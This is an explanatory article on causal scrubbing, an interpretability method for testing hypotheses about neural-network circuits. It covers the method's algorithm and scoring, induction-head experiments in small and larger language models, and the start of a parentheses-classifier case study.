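# Causal scrubbing on real circuits: results and criticisms

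## How causal scrubbing tests an explanation

Causal scrubbing tests explanations of how a neural network produces a behaviour. It replaces the network's activations (its internal values) with activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should not hurt performance, then measures how much performance remains. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in December 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*, a post by Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and six colleagues.

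Causal scrubbing is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithms trained networks run. Training adjusts a network's weights until it performs well, but it doesn't produce a description of the resulting algorithm. Researchers have to reconstruct the algorithm afterwards, usually one behaviour at a time, and they can easily settle on an explanation that fits the examples they happened to look at.

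### Inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector called an embedding. Layers of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then build on these vectors. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while MLPs process each position separately. Some small research models have no MLPs.

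An attention head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head scores how strongly position *i* should draw on position *j* by taking the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j*. A softmax turns the scores for all available positions into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values at those positions, and an output matrix converts that sum into the head's output. The queries and keys therefore determine where the head attends, and the values and output matrix determine what it outputs from those positions. An induction head, for instance, attends back to B after a sequence A B ... A, which helps the model predict that B comes next. An experimenter can change the head's queries, keys and values separately.

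Every component adds its output to a running total at its position, called the residual stream. By the last layer, this total is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. In a comment on the Redwood Research post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explained that this is convenient because the input to any component is the sum of what earlier components added. One can therefore draw the model as a computational graph, in which nodes are operations and edges carry values between them, with an edge from every earlier component to every later one. An experimenter can then change one term of the sum without changing the others.

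A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour. Much of the field relies on the conjecture that small subnetworks perform most of the computation for any given capability of a language model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests this conjecture.

Most of these experiments measure performance by log loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its log loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. Researchers average the loss over a dataset, and a lower average is better.

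### The problem with ad hoc tests

Before causal scrubbing, researchers often tested explanations by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation and checking how the output changes. Nanda and Tom Lieberum studied a network that does modular addition and zeroed the frequencies they believed it relied on. The loss rose sharply, whereas zeroing other frequencies had no effect. Anthropic's researchers removed induction heads and found that models became worse at learning from their context. Another team proposed a circuit that GPT-2 uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence, then replaced everything outside that circuit with average values to see whether it could perform the task alone.

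These are sensible checks, but each team designed its own. Redwood Research argued that a reader had to understand both the explanation and the phenomenon in depth and then rely on judgement to assess a result, which would not scale to larger models or larger groups of researchers. Redwood wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a programmer states a property that the code should have and a tool generates the test cases.

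In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observed that ablations are much better for testing claims about which components matter than claims about what information each component handles. Knocking out an induction head can show that a model relies on it, but not whether the head finds its target by matching one earlier token or several.

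After causal scrubbing was proposed, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey from August 2024, still described most interpretability studies as using ad hoc evaluations with no shared theoretical foundation.

### What counts as a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing is an automatic test, so it needs a precise statement of the explanation and of what it explains. The quantity to explain is the expected value of a function *f* over a dataset *D*. Usually *f* contains both the model and its loss function, so the explanation has to account for the model's average loss on *D*. A hypothesis is a triple (*G*, *I*, *c*).

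- *G* is a computational graph of the model. It must give the same result as *f* on every input in the dataset, a condition known as extensional equality.
- *I* is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes are features that a person can state, such as "is the first number greater than 3?"
- *c* is the correspondence, which maps each node of *I* to a node of *G*. No two nodes of *I* may share a node of *G*, and wherever *I* has an edge, *G* must have an edge between the matching nodes.

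Each graph has one input node and one output node, and *c* matches input to input and output to output. The nodes of *G* that *c* picks out are the "important" ones. The researcher claims that any node left out makes no difference to the behaviour, and that nothing relevant flows along any edge that *G* has but *I* lacks.

The correspondence only pairs up nodes. It doesn't specify which pattern of activations represents "yes, greater than 3". The method therefore tests only whether inputs that share a value of the feature are interchangeable at that node. The researcher needs no theory of how the network encodes the feature, which makes hypotheses much easier to write. Redwood Research thought this was enough for a meaningful test, but acknowledged that it would not rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

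Researchers also have a good deal of freedom in drawing *G*, since any redrawing is legal if the output stays the same on every input. They can split a sum into its terms, merge several operations into one node, or duplicate a node whose output serves two purposes. One rewrite turns up often. Suppose someone guesses that an MLP computes roughly *g(x)*. They can write the MLP's output as

MLP(*x*) = *g(x)* + (MLP(*x*) − *g(x)*)

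and claim that the bracketed remainder is unimportant. If the guess is poor, the remainder will hold information that the model needs, and scrambling it will show up in the loss.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) later placed causal scrubbing within a general theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies a complicated system.

### The algorithm on a toy model

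The post explains the procedure with a small invented model. Each input is three numbers with a true-or-false label. Components A, B and C read the numbers and feed a fourth component, D, which produces the model's answer. Log loss scores that answer against the label. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second number is greater than 3, and D combines the two results with an OR. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number don't affect the answer.

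Take two inputs, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both with the label "true".

| Input | A: first number above 3? | B: second number above 3? | D: either one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7) | yes | yes | yes |
| (8, 0, 4) | yes | no | yes |

While the model runs on (5, 6, 7), an experimenter may replace A's activation with the one A produces on (8, 0, 4). Both first numbers exceed 3, so the two activations mean the same thing if the hypothesis is right. The experimenter may not do the same with B, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. Swapping D's activation is allowed because the OR is true for both inputs. C's activation may come from any input.

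A and B read the same input, but the test requires running A on one input and B on another. Causal scrubbing therefore treats the model as if it were "treeified", or rewritten so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Replacing an activation then means replacing every copy of the input upstream of it. The published code gets the same result without building the tree, by going through the graph one path at a time.

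The algorithm makes as many permitted replacements as it can, all in the same run, working backwards from the output. Here is one pass through the toy model, with made-up draws after the first two inputs:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset, say (5, 6, 7). Its label, "true", is the one that will score the model's answer.
2. Start at the output and look at D. D is important, so draw a random input that agrees with the reference on D's feature. Suppose the draw is (8, 0, 4).
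3. Move up to the components that feed D, with (8, 0, 4) now serving as their reference. For A, draw an input whose first number is above 3, say (9, 1, 2). For B, draw one whose second number is *not* above 3, say (2, 3, 6). C is unimportant, so it runs on any random input, say (1, 7, 5).
4. Move up again, to the numbers that A and B read. Only the first number should matter to A, so A receives the 9 along with a second and third number from some other random input. B likewise receives the 3, with a first and third number from yet another.
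5. Compute A, B and C from these numbers, feed the results to D, and record the loss against the original label. Repeat many times and average.

B is now "no", although it was "yes" in the original reference. This change is allowed because the algorithm first replaced D with an equivalent D, and everything upstream, including B, then had to be consistent with that replacement. Swapping B alone between the two inputs is forbidden because it would change a feature that matters under the hypothesis.

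If the hypothesis is correct, D still signals "yes" after the mixing and the loss doesn't change. Now suppose D actually requires *both* numbers to be above 3. On the original (5, 6, 7) it signals "yes", but in the scrubbed run it receives a "yes" from A and a "no" from B, so its signal flips and the loss against the label "true" rises. Or suppose A also responds to the third number. Step 4 scrambles that number, and the loss rises again. The researcher did not have to think of either test, because both follow mechanically from the hypothesis.

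When a node has several unimportant inputs, the algorithm takes them all from the same random example, but it draws a separate random example for each node. Chan and colleagues made a judgement call in choosing this over sampling every unimportant activation separately. Separate sampling would make the result depend on arbitrary choices in drawing *G*, such as whether a layer of attention heads appears as one node or eight. They also wanted the inputs to each part of the model to remain fairly realistic, though they were not sure which correlations they had to preserve to achieve this.

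Causal scrubbing picks a random input from the dataset, then picks a random second input from among those that share its feature value. Over many draws, the second input has the same distribution as the dataset. If 60% of the dataset has the answer "yes", then 60% of the second inputs do too, and each input within the "yes" group is as likely to be picked as before. Each node of the interpretation therefore receives each combination of feature values as often as it would on ordinary, unmixed inputs. Chan and colleagues proved that causal scrubbing has the maximum entropy, meaning it is the most random, of all the ways of choosing inputs for the treeified model that have this property. It breaks any relationship between activations that the hypothesis does not require.

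Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the Redwood Research post, guessed in a later comment on it that a simpler method, such as testing each claim separately, could not have done the job. Shlegeris considered the core contribution to be a single number for a whole explanation, and found it hard to see how to get one without applying every intervention at once. The parts of an explanation can each do fairly well in separate tests but fail when tested together.

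### The score

The single number is the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss) × 100%

The original loss is the untouched model's loss, and the scrubbed loss is the average from the procedure above. The baseline is the loss that counts as explaining nothing. Experiments set it differently, and the choice greatly affects the result.

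If the baseline loss is 1.0 and the original model's loss is 0.2, a scrubbed loss of 0.4 gives a score of (1.0 − 0.4) / (1.0 − 0.2), or 75%. The score can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it is not the share of a mechanism that someone has understood. If the replacements raise the loss to 1.1, the score is −12.5%. If they lower it to 0.1, which is better than the original model, the score is 112.5%. This can happen when scrubbing destroys a relationship between activations that hurt the original model's performance. Chan and colleagues call the percentage an arithmetic aid for comparing losses, and say that scores nearer 100% indicate predictions more consistent with the model.

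### Why resample?

To test a claim that a component does not matter, an experimenter replaces its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the component's average activation over the dataset. Causal scrubbing uses resampling ablation, which uses the component's activation on a different input from the dataset.

Redwood Research proposed that an activation "does not matter" if later parts of the model may depend on its having its usual range and spread, but do not use anything in it that is specific to the current input. Resampling fits this reading closely because an activation from a random other input has all the usual properties but no connection to the right answer. "Does not matter" can hardly mean that the model ignores the activation entirely, since replacing it with an enormous number wrecks the model in practice. Zero and mean ablation test a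 different claim, that one could delete or freeze the component.

Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which replacing a component's activation with zero or its mean can mislead. One is that zero, and often the mean, may be a value the component never takes. If its activations form a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty middle. The rest of the model was never trained on such a value, so the ablated model may perform better or worse than it should.

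The direction of the error can also be arbitrary. Their example is a model that predicts a number and happens to give larger answers when one module is fixed at its average, even though the module is irrelevant on the data being tested. Mean ablation makes the module look important if the model already tends to guess too high on those data, but improves the model's guesses if they tend to be too low.

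The last problem is that a constant doesn't vary, and variation can matter. Suppose a model has modules M1, M2 and M3 but normally uses only the first two. During training, random dropout sometimes switched M2 off, and the model learned to fall back on M3 when that happened. Setting M2 to zero triggers this fallback, so performance barely changes and M2 seems useless. Replacing M2's activation with its activation from another input doesn't trigger the fallback. The model then uses the wrong information and its performance drops, which correctly shows that it normally relies on M2.

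A related technique, causal tracing, corrupts activations with random noise and then restores them piece by piece to locate where information about a fact passes through the model. Redwood Research objected that noise also produces activations unlike any the model had in training, and that it may have no effect if the original activation is much larger than the noise.

These arguments all rest on constructed cases, and the draft itself describes the last one as somewhat unrealistic. Other researchers later studied how much the choice changes the scores of real circuits. Resampling can also put a model in unfamiliar states. The model really does produce each activation, but a scrubbed run combines them in ways that no single input would. A proponent can reply that the hypothesis implies these combinations are harmless, and that the test is meant to check this implication. That reply is fair,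 but a poor score could still mean either that the explanation has the mechanism wrong or that it has the mechanism right and omits some background correlation the model needs to run normally.

### Specific hypotheses face harder tests

A score means little unless we know how much the hypothesis claimed. At one extreme, a researcher can propose that everything in the model matters. This hypothesis permits no internal swaps, so the scrubbed model is identical to the original and recovers 100% of the loss, even though the hypothesis explains nothing.

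The toy model shows what happens between the extremes. If the hypothesis describes only D, as an OR of two comparisons, without specifying where D gets its information, the algorithm may replace the whole input with another that has the same answer. A, B and C all run on that one replacement, so every natural relationship between them stays intact. If the hypothesis also specifies what A and B compute, the algorithm can run A, B and C on three different inputs. If it further specifies that A reads only the first number and B only the second, the algorithm can also replace the numbers that each is supposed to ignore. Each added claim could be wrong, and the algorithm tests it by making the swaps it allows.

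For this reason, scores normally fall as explanations become more detailed, and a middling score for a detailed hypothesis can reflect more understanding than a high score for a vague one. In the post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a more specific hypothesis is one that makes more claims about the mechanism and permits more extreme interventions. The method has no rule for weighing specificity against score. Chan and colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers prefer the more specific of two explanations, all else being equal, but they treated a formal definition of that preference as out of scope. In a comment that was enthusiastic overall, Nanda worried that causal scrubbing might set the bar too high for what counts as a legitimate circuit.

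Redwood Research intended researchers to handle the trade-off by starting with a broad hypothesis that the model's behaviour supports. They would then make it more specific one claim at a time, using the score to identify which claim the behaviour doesn't support.

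## Results on induction heads in a two-layer language model

Redwood Research tried this stepwise refinement on induction heads, for which the AI company Anthropic had already published a detailed mechanism. It used a language model with two layers, eight attention heads in each, and no MLPs. Researchers number heads by layer and then by position, both from zero, so head 1.5 is the sixth head in the second layer.

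The researchers found the relevant heads by looking at attention patterns on text with repeated names. The model splits the surname "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". From a later "urs", head 1.6 attends to an earlier "ley", the token that followed the previous "urs". Head 1.5 behaves similarly. In layer 0, head 0.0 attends mostly to the previous token, but sometimes to the current token or the start-of-text token.

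The test data came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in sequences of 300 tokens that the model had not seen in training. Induction is no help on many tokens, so the researchers kept only the examples whose last visible token was on a list. To build the list they compared two crude predictors for every pair of adjacent tokens A and B. One uses only how often B follows A in general. The other also counts what has happened so far in the same text:

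log-odds of B after A = general log-odds + β(*m* − *n*)

Here *m* is the number of earlier A's followed by B, *n* is the number followed by something else, and β sets how much the count matters. The researchers put a token A on the list if the second predictor's average loss was lower than the first's by more than a small threshold. This filter does not depend on the actual next token, so the dataset still includes cases where induction gives the wrong answer. The researchers guessed that other ways of choosing tokens would give similar results, but reported that scores fall when the test covers every token.

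On the selected tokens, the original model's loss is 0.160. When heads 1.5 and 1.6 run on an unrelated sequence and everything else runs on the real text, the loss rises to 0.213. The two heads contribute this gap of 0.053, and every score below is a share of it. A score of 0% means that an explanation does no better than feeding the induction heads the wrong text, not that the whole model has stopped working.

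Redwood simplified the general algorithm for these experiments by pairing each example with one other sequence and using the same pairing in every test, which made the comparisons less noisy. Nearly all the hypotheses specify which information reaches the induction heads, but not which features it represents. For these hypotheses, causal scrubbing amounts to resampling ablation along selected paths through the model.

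### Three claims about queries, keys and values

The standard account of induction describes a circuit of two heads in different layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, summarised how it works. With "Dursley" as the example, the steps are:

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head in layer 0 writes into the residual stream that "urs" came just before.
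2. At a later "urs", the induction head forms a query from the current token. This query matches the key at "ley", because that key carries the information about "urs".
3. The induction head attends to "ley" and copies it, which makes "ley" a more likely next token.

Redwood turned this into three claims about the induction heads: their queries depend only on the embedding of the current token, their keys only on the previous-token head, and their values only on the embedding of the token the head attends to.

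To test the value claim, the researchers computed the values from the real embedding and the partner sequence's layer-0 outputs. They tested the query claim the same way. For the keys, replacing only the other seven layer-0 heads would show that the keys rely on head 0.0 but not what that head does. The researchers therefore also took head 0.0's attention pattern from the partner sequence and let real information through only from the immediately preceding position.

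Tested alone, the query claim recovered 51% of the loss, the key claim 79%, and the value claim 90%. When all three were tested together, they recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

The separate shortfalls are 49, 21 and 10 points. If they added up, the joint test would have recovered 20% instead of the measured 35%, so the errors overlap. One plausible reason is that a head has to attend to the right place before it matters what it copies, so a slightly wrong value lowers the score little further once a bad query has sent the attention elsewhere. Although the definition of the score doesn't require it, multiplying the three separate scores gives 36%, and the same multiplication comes within two points of the joint score for every later hypothesis in the series.

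### Five revisions

Redwood revised the explanation five times. The columns give the score for each part tested alone and then for the whole.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All layer-0 heads, through their usual attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
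| Four layer-0 heads left unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads treated as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The largest gain came from including the other layer-0 heads. Attention heads often put substantial weight on the current position. A layer-0 head that does this adds a predictable transformation of the current token's embedding to the residual stream, which then carries the same information in a second form. The induction heads developed alongside these outputs and probably learned to read them, but the standard account leaves them out. The first revision restored them but still took every layer-0 attention pattern from the partner sequence, so the induction heads could rely on how a layer-0 head usually attends but not on how it attended in this particular text. The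 joint score rose from 35% to 62%. The value score reached 97%, and the researchers did not revise that part of the hypothesis again.

In the second revision, Redwood allowed for longer matches by letting the queries and keys draw on the current token and the two before it. In "Mr. Dursley ... Mrs. Durs", both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence, which is better evidence that "ley" comes next than one matching token would be. The keys might also carry information about which tokens are worth copying. With this change, the score rose to 76%. The researchers tried other sets of positions and found that these three were the smallest set that captured nearly all the effect.

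The next problem came partly from the test. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, often attend to every copy of the current token in the text so far. In layer 0 this hardly affects their output, because all the copies have the same embedding. Attending to five instances of "Democratic" gives the same result as attending to one. But the attention pattern depends on where the copies are, so a pattern from another sequence puts weight on the wrong positions in this one. Averaged over many texts, such a head might put a weight of only 0.3 on its own position, even if in each text nearly all its attention goes to matching tokens. Scrubbing the pattern therefore destroyed a clean signal about the current token, even though the explanation included no claim that this signal was unimportant. Head 0.0 caused a milder version of the same problem whenever it attended to tokens other than the previous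 one.

Redwood's third revision left all four of these heads untouched when computing the queries and keys. This raised the score to 91%, but the hypothesis no longer described how half of layer 0 behaves.

To recover some of that detail, the fourth revision used the rewriting trick to split the output of each of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 into a guess and a remainder. The guess is what the head would output if it attended only to the current token. For the queries, the researchers kept the real guess and took the remainder from the partner sequence. They returned the keys to the three-token version. The query score was 97%, only one point lower than with the heads untouched, and the joint score was 86%.

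Most of the remaining loss came from the keys, particularly at positions where head 0.0 does not attend to the previous token. For example, some apostrophes and quotation marks take up two tokens, and in "I've" the head skips both and attends from "ve" to "I". The researchers classified a position as atypical if the previous token is part of one of four quotation characters or is "a" or "an", or if the current token is a full stop or "to", and as typical otherwise. They then replaced head 0.0's attention at each position only with its attention at the same position in a sequence where that position had the same classification. This raised the key score from 91% to 94% and the joint score to 89%.

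Only that last hypothesis in the series works like the toy example of numbers above 3, letting inputs replace each other because they share a stated feature. The researchers called it "clearly somewhat wrong". Its atypical class mixes positions where head 0.0 attends two tokens back with positions where it does something else. They kept the rule simple and noted that it would be easy to improve.

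### What the revisions gained and gave up

The first three revisions all returned real information to the induction heads, which would normally raise the score whether or not the researchers' reasons for the revisions were right. The rise from 35% to 91% is therefore weaker evidence for those reasons than it looks, but it does locate the missing information. The 27-point gain from the other layer-0 heads shows that the induction heads use those heads' outputs, though not necessarily in the way the researchers had in mind.

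The fourth revision is better evidence because it removed information. If heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 had been passing important information about earlier words to the induction heads, replacing the remainder should have damaged the queries, but the score fell by one point. In forming these queries, then, the three heads behave almost as if they attended only to the current token.

Redwood said that it was happy with the 91% but unhappy with how little the hypothesis specified. The 89% version describes what all eight layer-0 heads contribute, but ranking the hypotheses by score alone would still favor the 91% version. The 89% version also leaves about 0.006 of loss unexplained, and the researchers considered none of their hypotheses fully specific or fully understandable to a person. For instance, the hypotheses identify the tokens that the queries and keys draw on, but not how a match on one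 token is weighted against a match on three.

### A stricter test, and a second behaviour

Part of the shortfall may have been unrelated to induction. The 0.053 gap measures everything that heads 1.5 and 1.6 contribute on the selected tokens, and Redwood suspected from the start that these heads also did other things. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, also at Redwood, followed this up in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). Their model had the same design, with the previous-token head and the two induction heads in the same places.

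They made the test harder by using every token in 100,000 text samples instead of a selected subset, and by measuring the absolute change in loss at each token. Improvements and deteriorations therefore counted equally as errors, whereas they can offset each other in an average of ordinary losses. Their method, path patching, replaces the activations carried along chosen paths and involves no claims about features, so it is close to what Redwood had already done here.

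The value claim explained 64.1% of the effect, the query claim 48.7%, the key claim 53.3% and all three together 28.2%. These scores were lower than Redwood's earlier figures, by about 26 points each for the value and key claims. The key score was lower even though this version of the claim was more lenient and let head 0.0 use any token up to the current one.

Adding the other layer-0 heads at the relevant positions brought the joint score to 48.6%. This helped the values and queries a lot, but the keys reached only 55.8%, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspected that tokens further back mattered. A wider window raised the joint score to 55.2%, and three tokens was again the shortest window that worked well. The two experiments show the same gaps in the minimal explanation, despite using different measures and tokens. However, they are not independent, since they came from the same organisation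 and apparently used the same model.

The researchers then looked at individual tokens to find where the explanation still failed. With only the claimed paths intact, the model did worse on words such as "Newport" whenever they had already appeared in the text, even where the preceding words gave no induction match. They proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots". A word that has occurred once is more likely to occur again, and some words repeat more than others, so the head attends to earlier tokens roughly in proportion to how often such tokens recur, without matching contexts.

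Two narrower datasets supported this reading. The three-token explanation left about a quarter of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, and more than half on tokens where copying something from earlier helps for whatever reason. Adding the paths that head 1.5 would need for parroting raised the joint score to 73.5%.

The absolute measure treats a lower loss than the original model's as a failure to reproduce that model, whereas an average would count it in the explanation's favor. For example, after "Newport Folk ... Newport", the original model predicts a second "Folk", but the text continues with "Jazz". A scrubbed model that is worse at induction gives "Jazz" a higher probability and so gets a lower loss.

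### What 35% means for the original account

Redwood described the experiment to some of the researchers who had proposed the mechanism in the induction heads paper and asked them to predict the result. They predicted a low score, roughly in the range that Redwood found.

Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head purely by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, so a head can meet the definition whatever its queries and keys are made of. They presented the two-head circuit as the most basic form. They wrote that more complex heads could match on more than the preceding token, and that more sophisticated ones would also use earlier heads when forming their queries. In its second revision, Redwood found matching on more than the preceding token in a model with only two layers.

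They also acknowledged that the evidence was narrow. Anthropic's earlier paper had worked out the mechanism from the weights for one induction head in one small model without MLPs, although the team had since done the same for others. Anthropic later found a software bug in that analysis. The corrected results showed that two of the model's induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, much as Redwood had found in a different model.

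The 35% does count against one claim by Olsson and colleagues, that in the small models they had studied, the match between the current token and the shifted key drives the attention of every induction head. Redwood's key test supports part of this claim, since a very strict version of the previous-token head retained 79% of the loss on its own. But a component can be necessary, and even the largest single influence, without being enough to reproduce what the head does, and Redwood's minimal circuit fell well short of reproducing it. The missing part can't be the alternative mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in OpenAI's GPT-2, where an earlier head passes along the position of the previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it. Redwood's model supplies positions only to queries and keys, so they never enter the residual stream, where a later head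 could read them.

The experiment does not undermine the larger claim by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They supported this claim with 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads, and they rated the evidence as strong for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones. Induction heads could account for most in-context learning even if their mechanism is messier than the textbook one. But the two-head circuit is not a complete description of the heads, and the ablations could not have shown this.

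### Induction in larger models

Later studies of larger models used other methods. The ones below did not produce a joint score to compare with 35% or 89%, but they show which information induction heads use in models with more layers and MLPs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the mechanism is more complex in such models.

The previous-token head's role in induction seems to carry over to larger models, though the most direct evidence is weak. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models with about a billion parameters or more, then tested the models on synthetic induction sequences. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE. All three models could barely do the task even before the heads were removed. Removing a matched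 random set of heads also cut OLMoE's accuracy, to 1.30%, but did not reduce Pythia's, so Pythia is the clearest case.

Like the two-layer model, larger models use more than one token of context. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) found that some induction heads specialise in long matching prefixes and others in short ones. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied a group of induction heads in one layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare seven times and found that one head attended mainly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally.

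They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each one three times in mixed order. Every token now had several possible successors, depending on which version it belonged to. Most of the heads came to attend more to successors from the matching version. In one head this pattern appeared only after the first three phrases, once there was enough repetition to tell the versions apart. A query built from the current token alone could not produce this pattern. But Saanum and Schulz only observed attention patterns and did not intervene to test how the rest of the model used them.

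In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic broke the queries and keys in Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. An attention score is a sum of products between query features and key features, so they could list the pairs that contributed most. They gave the model a text about visiting "Aunt Sally" that ends on a second "Aunt". The heads that fetched "Sally" combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", only where it affected the keys of selected heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

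A longer name made the mechanisms easier to tell apart. When the text first mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", the query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for "token after Mary", as the standard account predicts. Independently, the aunt-or-uncle features on the query and key sides match each other. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification, because several other pairs contribute as well. They also had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get a clear effect, probably because later heads compensated for the altered ones. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention.

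*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same model, early-layer induction heads often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One middle-layer head matches on rhyme. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because the two words share a vowel sound, and then promotes a line break. Others match a word with its translation, its antonym or an item in the same position in another list. The rhyming head is loose only in where it attends, and it copies the token it attends to as literally as any other induction head.

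In Redwood's small model, too, the simple hypothesis about values was nearly right, at 90% and then 97%, while most of the effort went into the queries and keys.

Some induction heads, though, copy the meanings of whole words rather than single tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found these "concept induction heads" in four models of about seven or eight billion parameters. When a word spans several tokens, as "waxwing" does, an ordinary induction head attends to the next token it should produce, while a concept induction head attends to the end of the word and carries over the meaning of the whole. When the researchers inserted these heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7b produced the Chinese translation of the word in the Spanish prompt.

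Feucht and colleagues then replaced the activations of each type of head with averages. Without its top concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. When it lost its top token heads instead, it could still translate but failed to copy nonsense. Both versions copied ordinary English words, since either type of head is enough for that. The pattern was similar in two of the other models and less clear in Pythia. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it had been told to repeat, and Llama-3-8b reproduced a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

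## Results on a model that checks parentheses

Redwood Research also tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if every parenthesis has a partner in the right order, so `(())()` is balanced and `())(()` is not. A simple algorithm solves this task exactly, which makes it easier to say what the model might be computing than it was for the induction heads. The researchers already had an informal account of what each part of the model does from earlier, unpublished work, and they used causal scrubbing to check it. Unlike most of the induction hypotheses, the account includes which feature each component represents, as in the toy example with numbers above 3.

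The model has three layers, each with two attention heads and an MLP. Its input is a start marker at position 0, up to 40 parentheses starting at position 1, and an end marker. The heads can attend to symbols both before and after a given position. The model gives its answer at position 0, so the attention heads have to move anything it computes at other positions to position 0.

About 92% of the training data were random strings of even length. The rest included strings of odd length and tricky strings that had fooled other models. The researchers tested their explanations only on the random strings, after raising the share of balanced ones to about 26%. The model has an accuracy of 99.99% and a loss of 0.0003 on these random strings. It does worse on the tricky strings, and the researchers found it easier to explain a behaviour the model actually has. They said that if they repeated the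 work, they would also train the model only on random strings.

### Counting from the right

One way to check whether a string of parentheses is balanced is to start at the right-hand end with a depth of 0, add 1 at every `)` and subtract 1 at every `(`. The string is balanced if the depth ends at 0 and never drops below 0. This model works from the right, probably because it gives its answer at the left-hand end, but working from the left would do just as well.

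An attention head takes weighted averages and doesn't keep a running count. The researchers therefore proposed that the model tracks a proportion, *p*ᵢ, which is the share of open parentheses among all the symbols from position *i* to the end. A share of exactly 0.5 corresponds to a depth of 0, and a share above 0.5 to a negative depth. For `())(()`, the values are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
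|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Depth, counting from the right | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of open parentheses from here on | 3/6 | 2/5 | 2/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0/1 |

At position 1 the share is 0.5, so the string has as many open parentheses as closed ones and passes the equal-count test. But at position 4 the remaining symbols are `(()`, and two of the three are open. The depth there is −1, so the string fails the depth test and is unbalanced.

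The model also seems to check whether the first symbol is open. This is redundant, because a string that begins with `)` always fails one of the other two tests. The same components appear to handle this check and the equal-count test, so the researchers merged the two into what one could call the start-and-count test. Their informal account assigns the work as follows:

- Head 0.0 attends about equally to its own position and to everything on its right. Open and closed parentheses push its output in opposite directions, so the output at position *i* encodes *p*ᵢ.
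- The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 convert these shares into yes-or-no results. They compute the start-and-count result at position 1 and a depth result at every position.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the start-and-count result from position 1 to position 0.
- Head 2.1 checks whether the depth test passed at every position, and writes the result to position 0.

The researchers already had signs that this was not quite right. They had estimated how far heads 2.0 and 2.1 each pushed the answer towards "balanced" or "unbalanced" on many strings. Both heads behaved as expected on balanced strings and on strings that failed only the start-and-count test. On strings that failed only the depth test, head 2.0 should have pushed towards "balanced", but about half the time it pushed towards "unbalanced". Head 2.1 sometimes pushed towards "balanced" on strings that failed both tests.

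### The nine experiments

To set the 0% level of the score, the researchers shuffled the labels among the strings and got a loss of 4.30 and an accuracy of 61%. The accuracy is about what chance predicts, since 0.26² + 0.74² is roughly 0.62. The loss is so high because the model is extremely confident and gets about 39% of the shuffled labels wrong, with an average loss of about 11 on each. One percentage point of the score corresponds to about 0.043 of loss.

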